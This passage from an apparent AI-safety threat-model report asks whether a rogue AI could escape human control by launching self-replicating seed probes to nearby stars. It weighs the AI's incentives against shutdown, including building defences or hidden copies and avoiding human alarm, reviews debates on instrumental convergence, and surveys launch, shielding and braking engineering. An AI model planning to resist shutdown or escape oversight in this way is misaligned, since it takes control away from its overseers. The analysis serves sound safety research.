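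The commenter's distinction matters a great deal for the decision to launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay put a billionth of the galaxies out of the AI's reach. An AI that valued galaxies linearly should then wait a year if that improved its odds of success by more than one part in a billion, which a year of engineering surely would. The receding galaxies are therefore a poor reason to rush the launch of a fragile probe. The AI would have a much better reason to hurry if a rival were about to launch its own probes or humans were about to shut it down.

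### Reasons to stay at home

If people were still debating whether to shut the AI down, seeing it launch unauthorised probes to other stars might convince them to do it. In the worked example, an AI with a satiable goal should not launch if the reaction would lower its chance of success at home by more than half a percentage point. This risk matters much less to an AI that humans have already caught and are deleting.

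Building a launcher would also use energy and factory time that the AI could otherwise put into defences or hidden copies for its struggle on Earth, and it would face this choice when it was under the most pressure. How much it would give up depends on the launcher's size and whether it had built one in advance.

Resources in the Solar System are easier to use than those around other stars. The Sun contains more than 99 percent of the Solar System's mass, and an AI could expand for a long time before it ran short. Soares considers a similar objection, that an AI would leave the Earth alone because the Sun has so much more energy. He replies that the AI doesn't have to choose, since it can harvest anything that yields more energy than it takes to get. The same reasoning extends to other stars if the AI is secure and has time. It is much weaker for an AI with only a few months left, which may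 have to choose. But humans could take back nearby resources, so they are no substitute for a distant backup.

Finally, the AI would have to give its successor, the seed, the right goals. The seed would act for thousands of years without supervision, so the AI would face the same alignment problem its makers did. If the seed or its copies ended up with a different goal, the AI would have created a rival with access to a galaxy's resources. Bostrom lists a similar worry, an AI's fear for its own stability, among the reasons why even an AI in full control might decline to develop some technology. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* likewise expects a strategic AI to regard uncontrolled replication as a major risk. In the linear example, a 99 percent chance that the seed would lose the goal cuts its expected value from a billion stars to ten million, which still favours launching. But this assumes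 that a seed with the wrong goal is merely useless. If the AI considers some outcomes worse than an empty galaxy, launching a badly made seed could be worse than not launching one.

### Philosophers who doubt instrumental convergence

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates the claim that resources would be useful to an AI from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his own goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it and because he might fail. As in the worked example, the decision depends on what the AI would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

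He then imagines an AI whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would be more likely than average to make. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that open up more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. The bias towards having more choices later can favour risking death. In one of his cases, the AI can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives it faces the same decision again. An AI with random desires will tend to play, because playing leads to more decisions.

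Gallow does not discuss launching a seed, but two of his three biases would favor it. A seed that humans can't reach or retrain would preserve the AI's desires, and another star would open up many later choices. The third bias, toward leaving less to chance, would count against a launch with a 1 percent chance of success.

One objection is that a misaligned AI's goals would not be a random draw. Gallow's space of desires includes every possible attitude to the act of launching, so the AIs that would love to launch are largely cancelled out by those that would hate to. But developers train AI systems to get results, and a system that cares about results has more reason than a random one to value the means to them. Gallow accepts the random draw only for the sake of argument, and grants that a trained AI might simply want to do the task it was trained for. His formal examples also contain little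 that resembles gathering resources now to use later, which is what the thesis is mainly about.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that to predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that nobody has shown this. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't endanger anyone.

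Thorstad makes the same complaint about the formal results. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that if you shuffle an AI's values among the possible outcomes, keeping options open is better than shutting down under most of the shuffles. Thorstad replies that we can't learn much about the AI that training produces by counting shuffles. Similarly, a person could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but having many bad options doesn't make them more likely to choose one.

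Thorstad cites a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence that modern systems understand such things. He reports that he told it to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and that it refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. A refusal in a conversation is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do with real power. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face looks like instrumental behaviour on a small scale, but it isn't evidence of any larger ambition.

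Thorstad's bank robbery is also a poor analogy for a launch. Unlike a robbery, a probe sent to an apparently empty star harms nobody for a very long time, so an AI with scruples about hurting people might still send one. Escape therefore requires a less extreme motive than a takeover on Earth, even if humanity eventually loses a great deal because of it.

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and proves that when one position clearly offers more power than another, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. In many cases, neither position clearly offers more. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict little about AI systems in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky, and more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A rogue AI would have many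 competitors on Earth but none at an uninhabited star, so the star would be attractive if the AI had poor prospects on Earth and a decent chance of getting there.

### Would a rational AI find expansion wasteful?

Sergey Popov made a different argument against expansion in 2026. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry*, he expects civilisations to hand more and more of their large decisions to AI systems. If people want to settle the galaxy mainly for prestige, romance or other irrational reasons, a rational AI might see no point in it.

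*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* replies that its small backup probes would serve caution and science rather than prestige, and need not take many resources. It calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 0.01c carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a large nuclear power station generates in half a day. A fast or heavy probe would need far more. This is a reasonable case for sending some probes, but only a modest number of well-controlled ones, so it leaves much of Popov's conclusion intact for an AI with a satiable goal.

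Neither argument is very strong if the AI has an unbounded goal. Whether expansion is wasteful depends on what the AI is trying to achieve, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, a rational AI could have almost any goal. Humans would consider a galaxy full of paperclip factories an absurd waste, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to stop at one star.

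## How much energy and equipment would a launch take?

A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries as much kinetic energy as the world uses in about eight days. Because of losses in the launcher, launching it would take two to five times as much. An AI in charge of a large economy might be able to supply that much energy, but building the launcher would be harder. The launcher would have to either deliver enormous power for a few hours or be hundreds of kilometres across.

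### The kinetic energy of a probe

At everyday speeds, kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared. Close to the speed of light that formula gives too small an answer, and the correct one is:

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the probe's mass and v is its speed. The factor γ (gamma) equals 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches the speed of light, c. The table gives the energy per tonne and compares it with world energy use in all forms (about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year) and with the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

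| Speed | γ | Kinetic energy per tonne | Equivalent world energy use | Equivalent solar output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2c | 1.02 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ J | 1.1 days | 5 billionths of a second |
| 0.5c | 1.15 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ J | 8.5 days | 37 billionths of a second |
| 0.9c | 2.29 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ J | 10 weeks | 310 billionths of a second |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ J | 11 months | 1,400 billionths of a second |

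The fast case is 4.5 times as fast as the slow case but takes 63 times as much energy. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c multiplies the energy by almost five but shortens the trip by only about a tenth.

A rocket would be much less efficient than a fixed launcher because it has to accelerate its own fuel. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket would need a starting mass about 670 times that of its payload to change speed by 0.5c, and about 450,000 times to change speed by 0.8c. They therefore use a fixed launcher to accelerate the probe and rockets only for braking, which the next section covers.

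### Pushing a sail with light

A laser sail is a very thin mirror attached to a spacecraft and pushed by a laser beam. It needs many gigawatts because light carries little momentum. A mirror that reflects a beam straight back gains twice the beam's momentum, so a beam of power P pushes a perfect mirror with a force of 2P/c. A gigawatt, the output of a large power station, gives a push of 6.7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object on Earth.

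Nobody knows how to build a single laser that strong. In *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), the physicist Philip Lubin proposed combining many lasers of about a kilowatt each into a phased array. They amplify light from the same master laser, so their waves stay in step and the array acts like one enormous lens.

The array has to be wide because every beam spreads. The distance at which the spot of light becomes as wide as the sail is:

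range = (array width × sail width) / (2 × wavelength)

With an array 10 kilometres wide, a sail 1 kilometre wide and infrared light, the whole beam hits the sail out to about 4.7 billion kilometres, a little beyond Neptune. After that, more and more of the light misses. Lubin calculates that leaving the laser on indefinitely adds at most 41 percent to the speed the probe has reached by that point, at least for probes travelling well below the speed of light.

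A sail also wastes most of the light's energy at first. A slow mirror reflects light with almost all its energy intact. As the mirror speeds up, the reflected light comes back redder and weaker, and the missing energy has gone into the probe's motion. Parkin (2022), in *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails*, worked out the least energy that the beam must carry. For a perfect mirror that catches all the light, it comes to:

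beam energy = ½(D − 1)mc², where D = √((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c))

Dividing the kinetic energy by this gives an efficiency of 18 percent at 0.2c, 42 percent at 0.5c and 77 percent at 0.9c. Real sails are less efficient. In Parkin's design for a tiny probe at 0.2c, the sail reflects 70 percent of the light and part of the beam misses it, so about 8 percent of the laser's energy becomes kinetic energy, based on his numbers. About half of the electricity is also lost in producing the laser light.

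### Throwing a probe with magnets

The other kind of launcher is an electromagnetic gun. In a coilgun, the probe flies down the middle of a long row of coils. Each coil switches on as the probe approaches and pulls it forward, then switches off before it can pull the probe back. A quenchgun stores the energy in superconducting coils beforehand and releases it by making them stop superconducting at the right moment.

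In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg explains why the probe must never touch the launcher. Existing railguns, in which the projectile slides along two rails, reach only a few kilometres per second, and friction and hot plasma wear away the rails. A coilgun avoids contact by using magnetic coils to push the probe, but it needs very fast switches, since a probe at 0.5c crosses a metre in under seven billionths of a second. The push from each coil is also limited, because the probe can be magnetized only so far before a stronger field stops helping, so Sandberg suggests using more coils.

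How many depends on how hard the probe can be pushed. For a constant acceleration a, as felt on board, the length of the accelerator is:

length = (γ − 1)c² / a

If the probe accelerates at 1,000 times Earth's gravity, the medium case needs an accelerator 9.5 astronomical units (au) long, where one au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That would stretch from the Sun to about the orbit of Saturn. It would presumably be a chain of separate stations that would have to stay in line while orbiting the Sun. A probe tough enough to withstand 15,000 times Earth's gravity would reduce the length to about 0.6 au. Sandberg considers such machines feasible but cumbersome and thinks lasers deserve more study.

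### The three cases

The next table applies both methods to the one-tonne probe. The laser figures assume an array 10 kilometres wide, a perfectly reflecting sail 1 kilometre wide, a constant force on the sail and a 50 percent energy loss in producing the light. The one tonne includes the sail, which would weigh about 200 kilograms at the density Parkin assumes. The accelerator figures assume 50 percent efficiency, as Armstrong and Sandberg do, and an acceleration of 1,000 times Earth's gravity.

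| | Slow (0.2c) | Medium (0.5c) | Fast (0.9c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser: electricity used | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ J | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ J | 3.0 × 10²⁰ J |
| Laser: peak power of the beam | 88 terawatts | 1,300 terawatts | 70,000 terawatts |
| Laser: time switched on | 39 hours | 12 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Accelerator: electricity used | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ J | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ J | 2.3 × 10²⁰ J |
| Accelerator: length | 1.3 au | 9.5 au | 79 au |

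The world uses energy of all kinds at an average rate of about 19 terawatts (19,000 gigawatts). Even in the slow case, where the electricity for one launch equals only 12 days of world energy use, the beam needs more than four times the world's average power use. Lubin's figures give a similar result. His largest array, also 10 kilometres wide, has a power of 50 to 70 gigawatts and would push 100 kilograms to about 0.01c. By his scaling rule, pushing a tonne to 0.2c would take tens of terawatts.

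A wider array can launch a probe with less power by pushing it for longer. An array ten times as wide keeps its beam on the sail ten times as far out, so it can push a tenth as hard for ten times as long. With an array 1,000 kilometres wide, the slow case would need less than one terawatt of light for a little over five months, which would take roughly half of the world's electricity. At the $500 per square metre that Parkin assumes, the mirrors and lenses would cost $500 trillion.

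### Breakthrough Starshot

The best-known attempt to develop a laser launcher was much less ambitious. In 2016 the billionaire Yuri Milner, who had read Lubin's roadmap, announced Breakthrough Starshot and pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, rockets would carry craft about as heavy as a paperclip into space. A 100-gigawatt laser array on the ground would then push each one to 0.2c in ten minutes, and the craft would reach the nearest star in a couple of decades.

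Parkin (2018) estimated in *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* that the laser would cost $8 billion and each launch would use $6 million worth of energy, assuming lasers at one cent per watt. Kelvin Long, a physicist who joined the project early, told Scientific American that lasers now cost about $100 per watt, which would bring the cost of 100 gigawatts to $10 trillion. He thought a launch was more likely in 30 or 40 years than in the 20 Milner had hoped for. Researchers have synchronized tens of lasers in a laboratory, but Starshot would need vastly more and would have to correct for atmospheric turbulence millions of times a second.

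Starshot is on hold, and its supporters and critics disagree about how much it achieved. Its executive director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American that he had paused the project and was trying to pass parts of it to others. The magazine reports that most of the $100 million never appeared, and Lubin says that his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. James Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success Part I*, replies that Starshot paused in 2024 to restructure and that nobody has cancelled it. He led its sail team for several years, so he is not a neutral judge. He estimates that the first phase cost $25 million and says that it found credible solutions on paper to all the main problems, which experiments still have to confirm. The final report, dated September 2023, remains unpublished. Related papers have continued to appear during the pause, according to Centauri Dreams'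 *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), and the plan now includes a mothership.

Even if Starshot had fully succeeded, it would not have produced anything like an escape probe. Its craft would have had no way to stop and couldn't have dug, refined or built anything. At 0.2c, a craft would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 42 minutes, so it would pass through another planetary system in hours or days. The team was unsure how much information such a small craft could send home, and Mason Peck, one of its engineers, said he would have valued a single yes-or-no answer. Starshot matters for the escape scenario because of its laser. Parkin's model predicts that a larger version could push probes past 0.9c.

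### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg asked what a civilisation could launch if it could use a star's entire energy output. In their scenario, the power comes from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in separate orbits around the Sun. The material for the collectors comes from dismantling Mercury.

The calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of their power launches rock into space, and the rest is used to process the rock or is lost. Half the rock is suitable for making solar collectors, and building them and putting them in the right orbits takes five years. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes a little over 31 years, and most of the mass is removed in the last four. The collectors can be crude. Half of Mercury's mass, spread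 around the Sun at the planet's distance, would make an iron shell half a millimetre thick, which is far thicker than a mirror needs to be.

The famous "six hours" is the result for probes that brake with fusion rockets. Each carries a 30-gram seed but weighs 15 tonnes at launch because of its rocket and fuel. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Accelerating 15 tonnes to 0.8c takes 9 × 10²⁰ joules.
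2. Two probes for every galaxy they could reach makes 1.52 billion probes, with a combined kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.
3. The swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful power and the launcher turns half of that into motion, which leaves a sixth of the Sun's output, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts.
4. Dividing the energy by the power gives 21,600 seconds, which is six hours.

With the other braking methods they consider, the answer ranges from 24 minutes to a little over two hours.

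The six-hour figure measures energy and is a poor guide to how long the job would take. Finishing in six hours would mean launching 70,000 probes a second, each weighing 15 tonnes, after first building all 1.52 billion of them. Armstrong and Sandberg don't expect anyone to do it this way. They argue that a civilisation with a million years to spare could complete the whole project with a small fraction of its resources.

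The launch time also depends heavily on the seed's mass. If the seed weighs 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the launch would take 11,400 years instead of six hours. Sandberg adds that if the fusion engine were also 45 percent less efficient, it would take a billion years, because a less efficient engine needs much more fuel to brake. He suggests that critics should concentrate on efficiency and payload mass, which seems right.

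A rogue AI wouldn't need 1.5 billion probes. Launching one 15-tonne probe takes about three years' worth of present world energy use, including launcher losses, but a finished Dyson swarm could supply that in 14 millionths of a second. An AI with even a tiny fraction of such a swarm would have more than enough energy for a launch.

### What could an AI launch from Earth?

An economy confined to Earth could launch gram-sized craft, and perhaps a very small seed, if lasers become as cheap as Starshot hoped. At the prices and efficiencies Parkin assumes for a ground-based laser, pushing 30 grams to 0.2c would take roughly $34 million of electricity and $17 billion of batteries or other storage to deliver it quickly enough. A large company could afford that, but nobody knows how to build a 30-gram seed, and that mass doesn't include anything to brake with.

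For one tonne at the same speed, the electricity would cost about $1.1 trillion and the storage about $570 trillion, around five years of the world's economic output. The 1,000-kilometre array would avoid most of the storage but would cost nearly as much. An array on the ground would also turn with the Earth, so most targets would drop out of its view every day. The AI would need several arrays or a target star close to the line of the Earth's axis. Either way, people would notice the laser using half of the world's electricity.

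Prices matter less to an AI that owns the mines and the robots. Parkin makes a similar point about a much larger project, a 100,000-tonne ship that a laser pushes to 0.07c over 20 days. The beam would need 380,000 terawatts, twice the power of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He calls this unthinkable at present, but thinks fusion or space-based solar power might supply it within a few centuries, and that the cost would fall as machines took over the labour.

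In the story at the start of this report, an AI launches thirty one-tonne probes at 0.5c over its last few months. Launching them by laser would take about 2 × 10²¹ joules of electricity, more than three years of world energy use. To collect that in 90 days, the AI would need an average of about 250 terawatts. Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth, and collectors there as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg's would have to cover about 84,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Austria. That is vast by present standards, but only about two-trillionths of a full Dyson swarm.

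Heavier or faster probes would take longer to power. If shielding and braking equipment raised the launch mass to 50 tonnes, launching one probe at 0.9c with an accelerator that is 50% efficient would use about 1.2 × 10²² joules. The same collectors would need almost a year and a half to gather that much energy.

Tonne-scale probes at any of the three speeds almost certainly require industry in space. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about mining Mercury, expanding the solar panels from one square kilometre to the area of Austria would take two or three five-year cycles, and the AI would still have to build the laser. An AI that began only when humans started to shut it down would be at least ten years too late.

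## Could a seed probe survive the voyage and stop at the other end?

A well-shielded probe could probably survive a flight to one of the nearest stars at up to about half the speed of light. Stopping there without a launcher to help is much harder. No brake that engineers have studied would clearly work for a one-tonne probe, even in the slow case.

### Gas and dust

Interstellar space near the Sun is almost empty. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) gives a density of about one atom per cubic centimetre, mostly hydrogen, with one grain of dust for every trillion atoms. A fast probe still hits a lot of gas and dust at full speed.

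Consider a grain with a radius of one micrometre, about the size of a bacterium and larger than most interstellar dust. It weighs roughly 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, and the formula for kinetic energy, (γ − 1)mc², gives:

at 0.2c: 0.0206 × 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 9 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 23 joules

at 0.9c: 1.29 × 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 9 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1,450 joules

A one-kilogram weight dropped from a little over two metres lands with about 23 joules. A rifle bullet carries about 1,450 joules, and the grain would deliver that much energy to a spot much smaller than a pinhead.

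Single atoms matter too, because they penetrate the probe. The table gives their energy in MeV (millions of electronvolts). In the medium case, it is about the energy of the protons that hospitals use to treat deep tumours.

| | Slow (0.2c) | Medium (0.5c) | Fast (0.9c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the one-micrometre grain | 23 J | 170 J | 1,450 J |
| Energy of a hydrogen atom | 19 MeV | 145 MeV | 1,200 MeV |
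| Graphite that would stop the atom | 2 mm | 8 cm | about 2 m |

*The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) calculates the damage to a probe travelling to Alpha Centauri at up to 0.5c. Each dust grain that hits the probe blasts out a small crater and melts the material around it. At 0.2c, dust would wear away 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres of the front surface, depending on how much dust lies along the route. The paper recommends a graphite shield one to three millimetres thick. Bailer-Jones allows about a centimetre, and points out that nobody has done the experiments, even at 0.05c to 0.1c.

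Either shield would be light if the probe were long and thin. A one-tonne probe five metres long might have a frontal area of only a tenth of a square metre, and a centimetre of graphite over that area would weigh a little over two kilograms. Eight centimetres, enough to stop the gas in the medium case, would weigh 18 kilograms. But the two metres of graphite for the fast case would weigh about 450 kilograms, nearly half the probe's mass. The gas atoms would also break up nuclei in that shield and send neutrons deeper into the craft.

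The fast case is also outside the range that Hoang and colleagues studied. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) states that no theory describes what happens when a grain hits a solid at close to the speed of light. It suggests protecting the probe with either a thick, heavy bulge at the front or a layer of ice that the probe keeps refreezing over a mesh of cold tubes.

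Large grains are the other danger. Hoang and colleagues found that a single grain of about 15 micrometres could destroy a one-gram craft at 0.2c. They think such a collision is very unlikely for their craft, which is only three millimetres wide. The front of the one-tonne probe is about 11,000 times larger, so the probe would have to survive hits from many more large grains. At 0.2c, a 15-micrometre grain has the energy of about 19 grams of TNT, which a tonne of well-protected machinery might withstand. At 0.9c, the same grain has the energy of more than a kilogram of TNT.

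A thin foil flying ahead of the probe could break up such grains before they hit. Charging the probe positively to repel them wouldn't work, because at 0.2c a typical grain would get within a billionth of a metre before turning back.

### Sending several probes to each target

Because no shield stops everything, a launch would include spares. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how many probes must set out for one to arrive on average:

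R = exp(d × A × ρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. Multiplying them gives the average number of dangerous grains a probe would hit. Their probes have no shields, fold up to a frontal area of one square centimetre and can survive a blow as strong as a grenade blast.

At 0.99c, R is about 31 for the most distant galaxies within reach, which the paper rounds up to 40 probes per galaxy. At 0.8c and 0.5c, R is below 2, so the paper uses two probes. Its claim that 40 probes would guarantee an arrival is too optimistic for the farthest galaxies. If each probe has a 1 in 31 chance of arriving, 40 probes have a 73 percent chance of at least one arrival, and a 99 percent chance would take about 140. Most galaxies are closer and would need fewer.

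The size of the probe matters far more, because its frontal area is in the exponent. Increasing that area from one square centimetre to ten would raise R at 0.99c from 31 to about 700 trillion. Spares can therefore replace shielding only for very thin probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the same numbers of spares for probes with 500-tonne seeds because a bigger probe has more ways to shield itself, though they admit that this assumption is arbitrary.

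A first launch to a nearby star would be much safer than the intergalactic launches Armstrong and Sandberg consider, since Proxima Centauri is about three billion times closer than their farthest target galaxies. Dust is far denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies, and they concede that this might make direct launches from the Sun to other galaxies unfeasible. They suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) outside the Milky Way. But over a few light-years, a handful of probes per star should cover random losses.

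### Decades or billions of years

Voyager 1 has been working for nearly 50 years, more than twice as long as the slow case would take to reach the nearest star. It is the best direct evidence that electronics can last for such a voyage, although it flies too slowly to test the shielding a faster probe would need. A self-replicating probe would also carry much more delicate equipment. Hein and Baxter list how to protect an AI from interstellar radiation among the problems researchers have neglected.

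At the same level of radiation, a billion-year flight to another galaxy would expose a probe to 50 million times the dose of a 20-year interstellar flight, and the probe would have to repair itself or carry its instructions in a very durable form. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the main difference between interstellar and intergalactic flights is the longer wait, and that if a probe's contents can lie inert for the first, they can probably do so for the second. That doesn't follow for short interstellar flights, since a probe that has to last for 20 years needn't be inert at all.

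Even a small power supply would be a problem. Uranium decays slowly enough to last the voyage, but a kilogram gives off only about a tenth of a milliwatt of heat. A probe could instead run a small reactor from time to time, but the reactor would also have to last.

One informal estimate, not based on a detailed design, allows 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and supporting systems per tonne of payload for flights between galaxies at 0.9c. A rogue AI wouldn't need to attempt such a flight on its first launch, because a colony at a nearby star could build the intergalactic probes later.

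### Braking with a rocket

A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust forwards. How much fuel it needs depends on its speed and the speed of the exhaust:

mass ratio = ((1 + β)/(1 − β))^(c/2u)

The mass ratio is the probe's mass before braking divided by its mass afterwards, β is its speed as a fraction of c, and u is the exhaust speed. If u is 0.1c, the exponent is 5, and the mass ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 8, in the slow case; 3⁵, or 243, in the medium case; and 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, in the fast case. The ratio rises so quickly because the rocket also has to slow down the fuel it hasn't burned yet.

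| Engine | Exhaust speed | Ratio at 0.2c | Ratio at 0.5c | Ratio at 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, Daedalus design | 0.033c | 470 | 17 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fusion, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume | 0.084c | 11 | 670 | 38 million |
| Round figure used above | 0.1c | 7.6 | 243 | 2.5 million |
| Antimatter, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume | 0.57c | 1.4 | 2.6 | 13 |

If the probe weighs one tonne at launch and its exhaust leaves at 0.1c, about 130 kilograms would remain after braking in the slow case, 4 kilograms in the medium case, and less than half a gram in the fast case. These figures include the engine, so the seed would be lighter still.

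No existing fusion engine comes close to this performance. Daedalus was to explode 250 fuel pellets a second. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser fusion laboratory, explodes one or two a day, and Bailer-Jones reports that laser fusion has so far released about 10,000 times less energy per pellet than Daedalus needed. He also describes a simpler engine that throws out the fragments of split atoms. One design has an exhaust speed of 0.017c and weighs 110 tonnes without fuel.

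Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the problem of the engine's weight by assuming that fuel makes up 95 percent of the rocket and that the probe gradually feeds the other 5 percent into the exhaust. Their 15-tonne probe ends up as a 30-gram seed, so its fusion engine can weigh only a few grams just before it stops. This is a much bolder assumption than the one about exhaust speed. They call their designs conservative, but say this claim is weakest for the efficiency of their fission rocket, where a small shortfall would greatly reduce the braking.

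Their fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, poses a smaller problem. Most of the reaction's energy goes to a neutron, which has no charge, so a magnetic nozzle can't steer it. Deuterium and helium-3 release about as much energy and produce only charged particles. Helium-3 is scarce on Earth, though an AI with mines on the Moon could collect some there.

### Braking against interstellar gas

A magnetic sail could slow the probe without fuel. It is a huge loop of superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance. Its magnetic field turns back charged particles in the probe's path, and each one takes away a little of the probe's momentum. Centauri Dreams' *Starship Detection* (2015) traces the idea to a failed design for an engine that would scoop up interstellar gas with a magnetic field and burn it as fuel. Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin showed how much drag the scoop would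 cause. The braking might produce a glow that a distant observer could see.

Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, simulated single protons as they flew into such a loop. Faster protons are harder to turn, and below a certain current the field barely affects them:

minimum current ≈ β × 1.55 million amperes

At 0.2c, that is 310,000 amperes. Zubrin and Andrews described a craft that would brake from 0.1c with a current of 159,000 amperes, but by Gros's formula it would hardly slow down. They treated the gas as a fluid that piles up in a shock wave in front of the sail, while Gros treated each particle separately. He acknowledges that it is unclear to what extent the shock wave would form, so his figures may be too pessimistic.

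Gros calculates that a 1,500-tonne craft with a loop 1,600 kilometres in radius, travelling at 0.1c, would reach Proxima Centauri in 58 years. A 400-tonne craft would be enough if the trip could take 100 years. He also finds that a 1.5-tonne craft could stop at Trappist-1, a star about 40 light-years away, but it would fly at 0.0033c and take about 12,000 years.

By his formulas, the one-tonne probe could cruise at no more than about 0.006c if it spent the last two light-years of the trip to Proxima Centauri braking, and the trip would take about 1,100 years. To brake from 0.2c over the same distance, the craft would have to weigh about 1,100 tonnes. Its trip would take about 80 years, rather than 21 without braking, because slowing down would take far longer than the cruise.

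These masses depend heavily on the weight of the wire. Gros assumes wire based on the best superconducting tapes of 2017. In his model, the total mass is proportional to the square of the wire's weight per ampere, because lighter wire makes a lighter craft, which needs a smaller loop. Wire ten times lighter would cut 1,100 tonnes to 11. Reaching one tonne would take wire about 34 times lighter, and nobody knows whether such a material is possible.

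A magnetic sail also brakes less effectively as it slows down. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) proposes adding an electric sail, a large grid of positively charged wires that repels positively charged particles in its path. Bailer-Jones expects either kind of sail to weigh tonnes and suit only craft that are already heavy.

### Braking with starlight

Starlight could also slow a sail as it approaches the star. *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri* (Heller and Hippke, 2017) simulated a sail that uses both the light and the gravity of the system's three stars. The fastest the sail could arrive and still stop was 0.046c, which means a flight of 95 years to the first star and another 46 to Proxima Centauri.

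The sail is about as light as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and measures 316 metres on each side. It weighs 86 grams including its 10-gram payload, which must cover a reflective coating as well as the instruments. A one-tonne craft with the same proportions would need a sail 34 kilometres across and could carry about 116 kilograms. It would have to withstand a deceleration of up to 1,600 times Earth's gravity.

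A light sail can brake more effectively at a brighter star. *Optimized trajectories to the nearest stars using lightweight high-velocity photon sails* (2017) cut the calculated flight time to Alpha Centauri to 75 years. It found that a flight to Sirius, although twice as far, could take only 69 years because the star's light could stop a sail arriving at 0.125c. Proxima Centauri alone is a poor target because it gives off only about a thousandth as much light as the Sun, which *Swarming Proxima Centauri* (2023) judged too weak to brake a probe. Magnetic sails, however, would work better near a dimmer star, since bright light would warm the superconductor until it stopped working.

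### The expansion of the universe as a brake

Over billions of years, the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. The probe's momentum halves each time the distances between galaxies double. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that probes sent to the most distant galaxies could therefore do without a large braking rocket.

On one set of cosmological figures, the expansion of the universe would take about 27 billion years to slow a probe from 0.5c to 0.1c. It wouldn't help on a flight to a nearby star, because gravity holds the galaxy together and the space inside it isn't expanding.

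### Which probes could stop at a nearby star?

The table compares the main options for a first launch. Every entry is a calculation, and nobody has built any of these brakes at the size and performance needed. The rocket entries give the launch mass per tonne left after braking, including the engine.

| Brake | Cruising speed | Launch mass | Travel time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight | 0.046c | 86 g | 95 years to Alpha Centauri | A seed of less than 10 g |
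| Magnetic sail, light craft | 0.006c | 1 t | 1,100 years to Proxima | The wait |
| Magnetic sail, heavy craft | about 0.1c | 400 t | 100 years to Proxima | A loop 430 km in radius |
| Fusion rocket | 0.2c | 8 t per tonne left | 21 years to Proxima | A very light fusion engine |
| Fusion rocket | 0.5c | 243 t per tonne left | 8.4 years to Proxima | Fuel, and the same engine |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.9c | 13 t per tonne left | 4.7 years to Proxima | Making antimatter, and shielding |

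The most credible choice is a heavy craft at roughly 0.05c to 0.1c. It would need relatively modest advances in superconductors or fusion, and it could carry a seed of many tonnes. However, the voyage would take 40 to 100 years, and the launch would be bigger because a 400-tonne craft at 0.1c has about 13 times the kinetic energy of the one-tonne probe at 0.5c.

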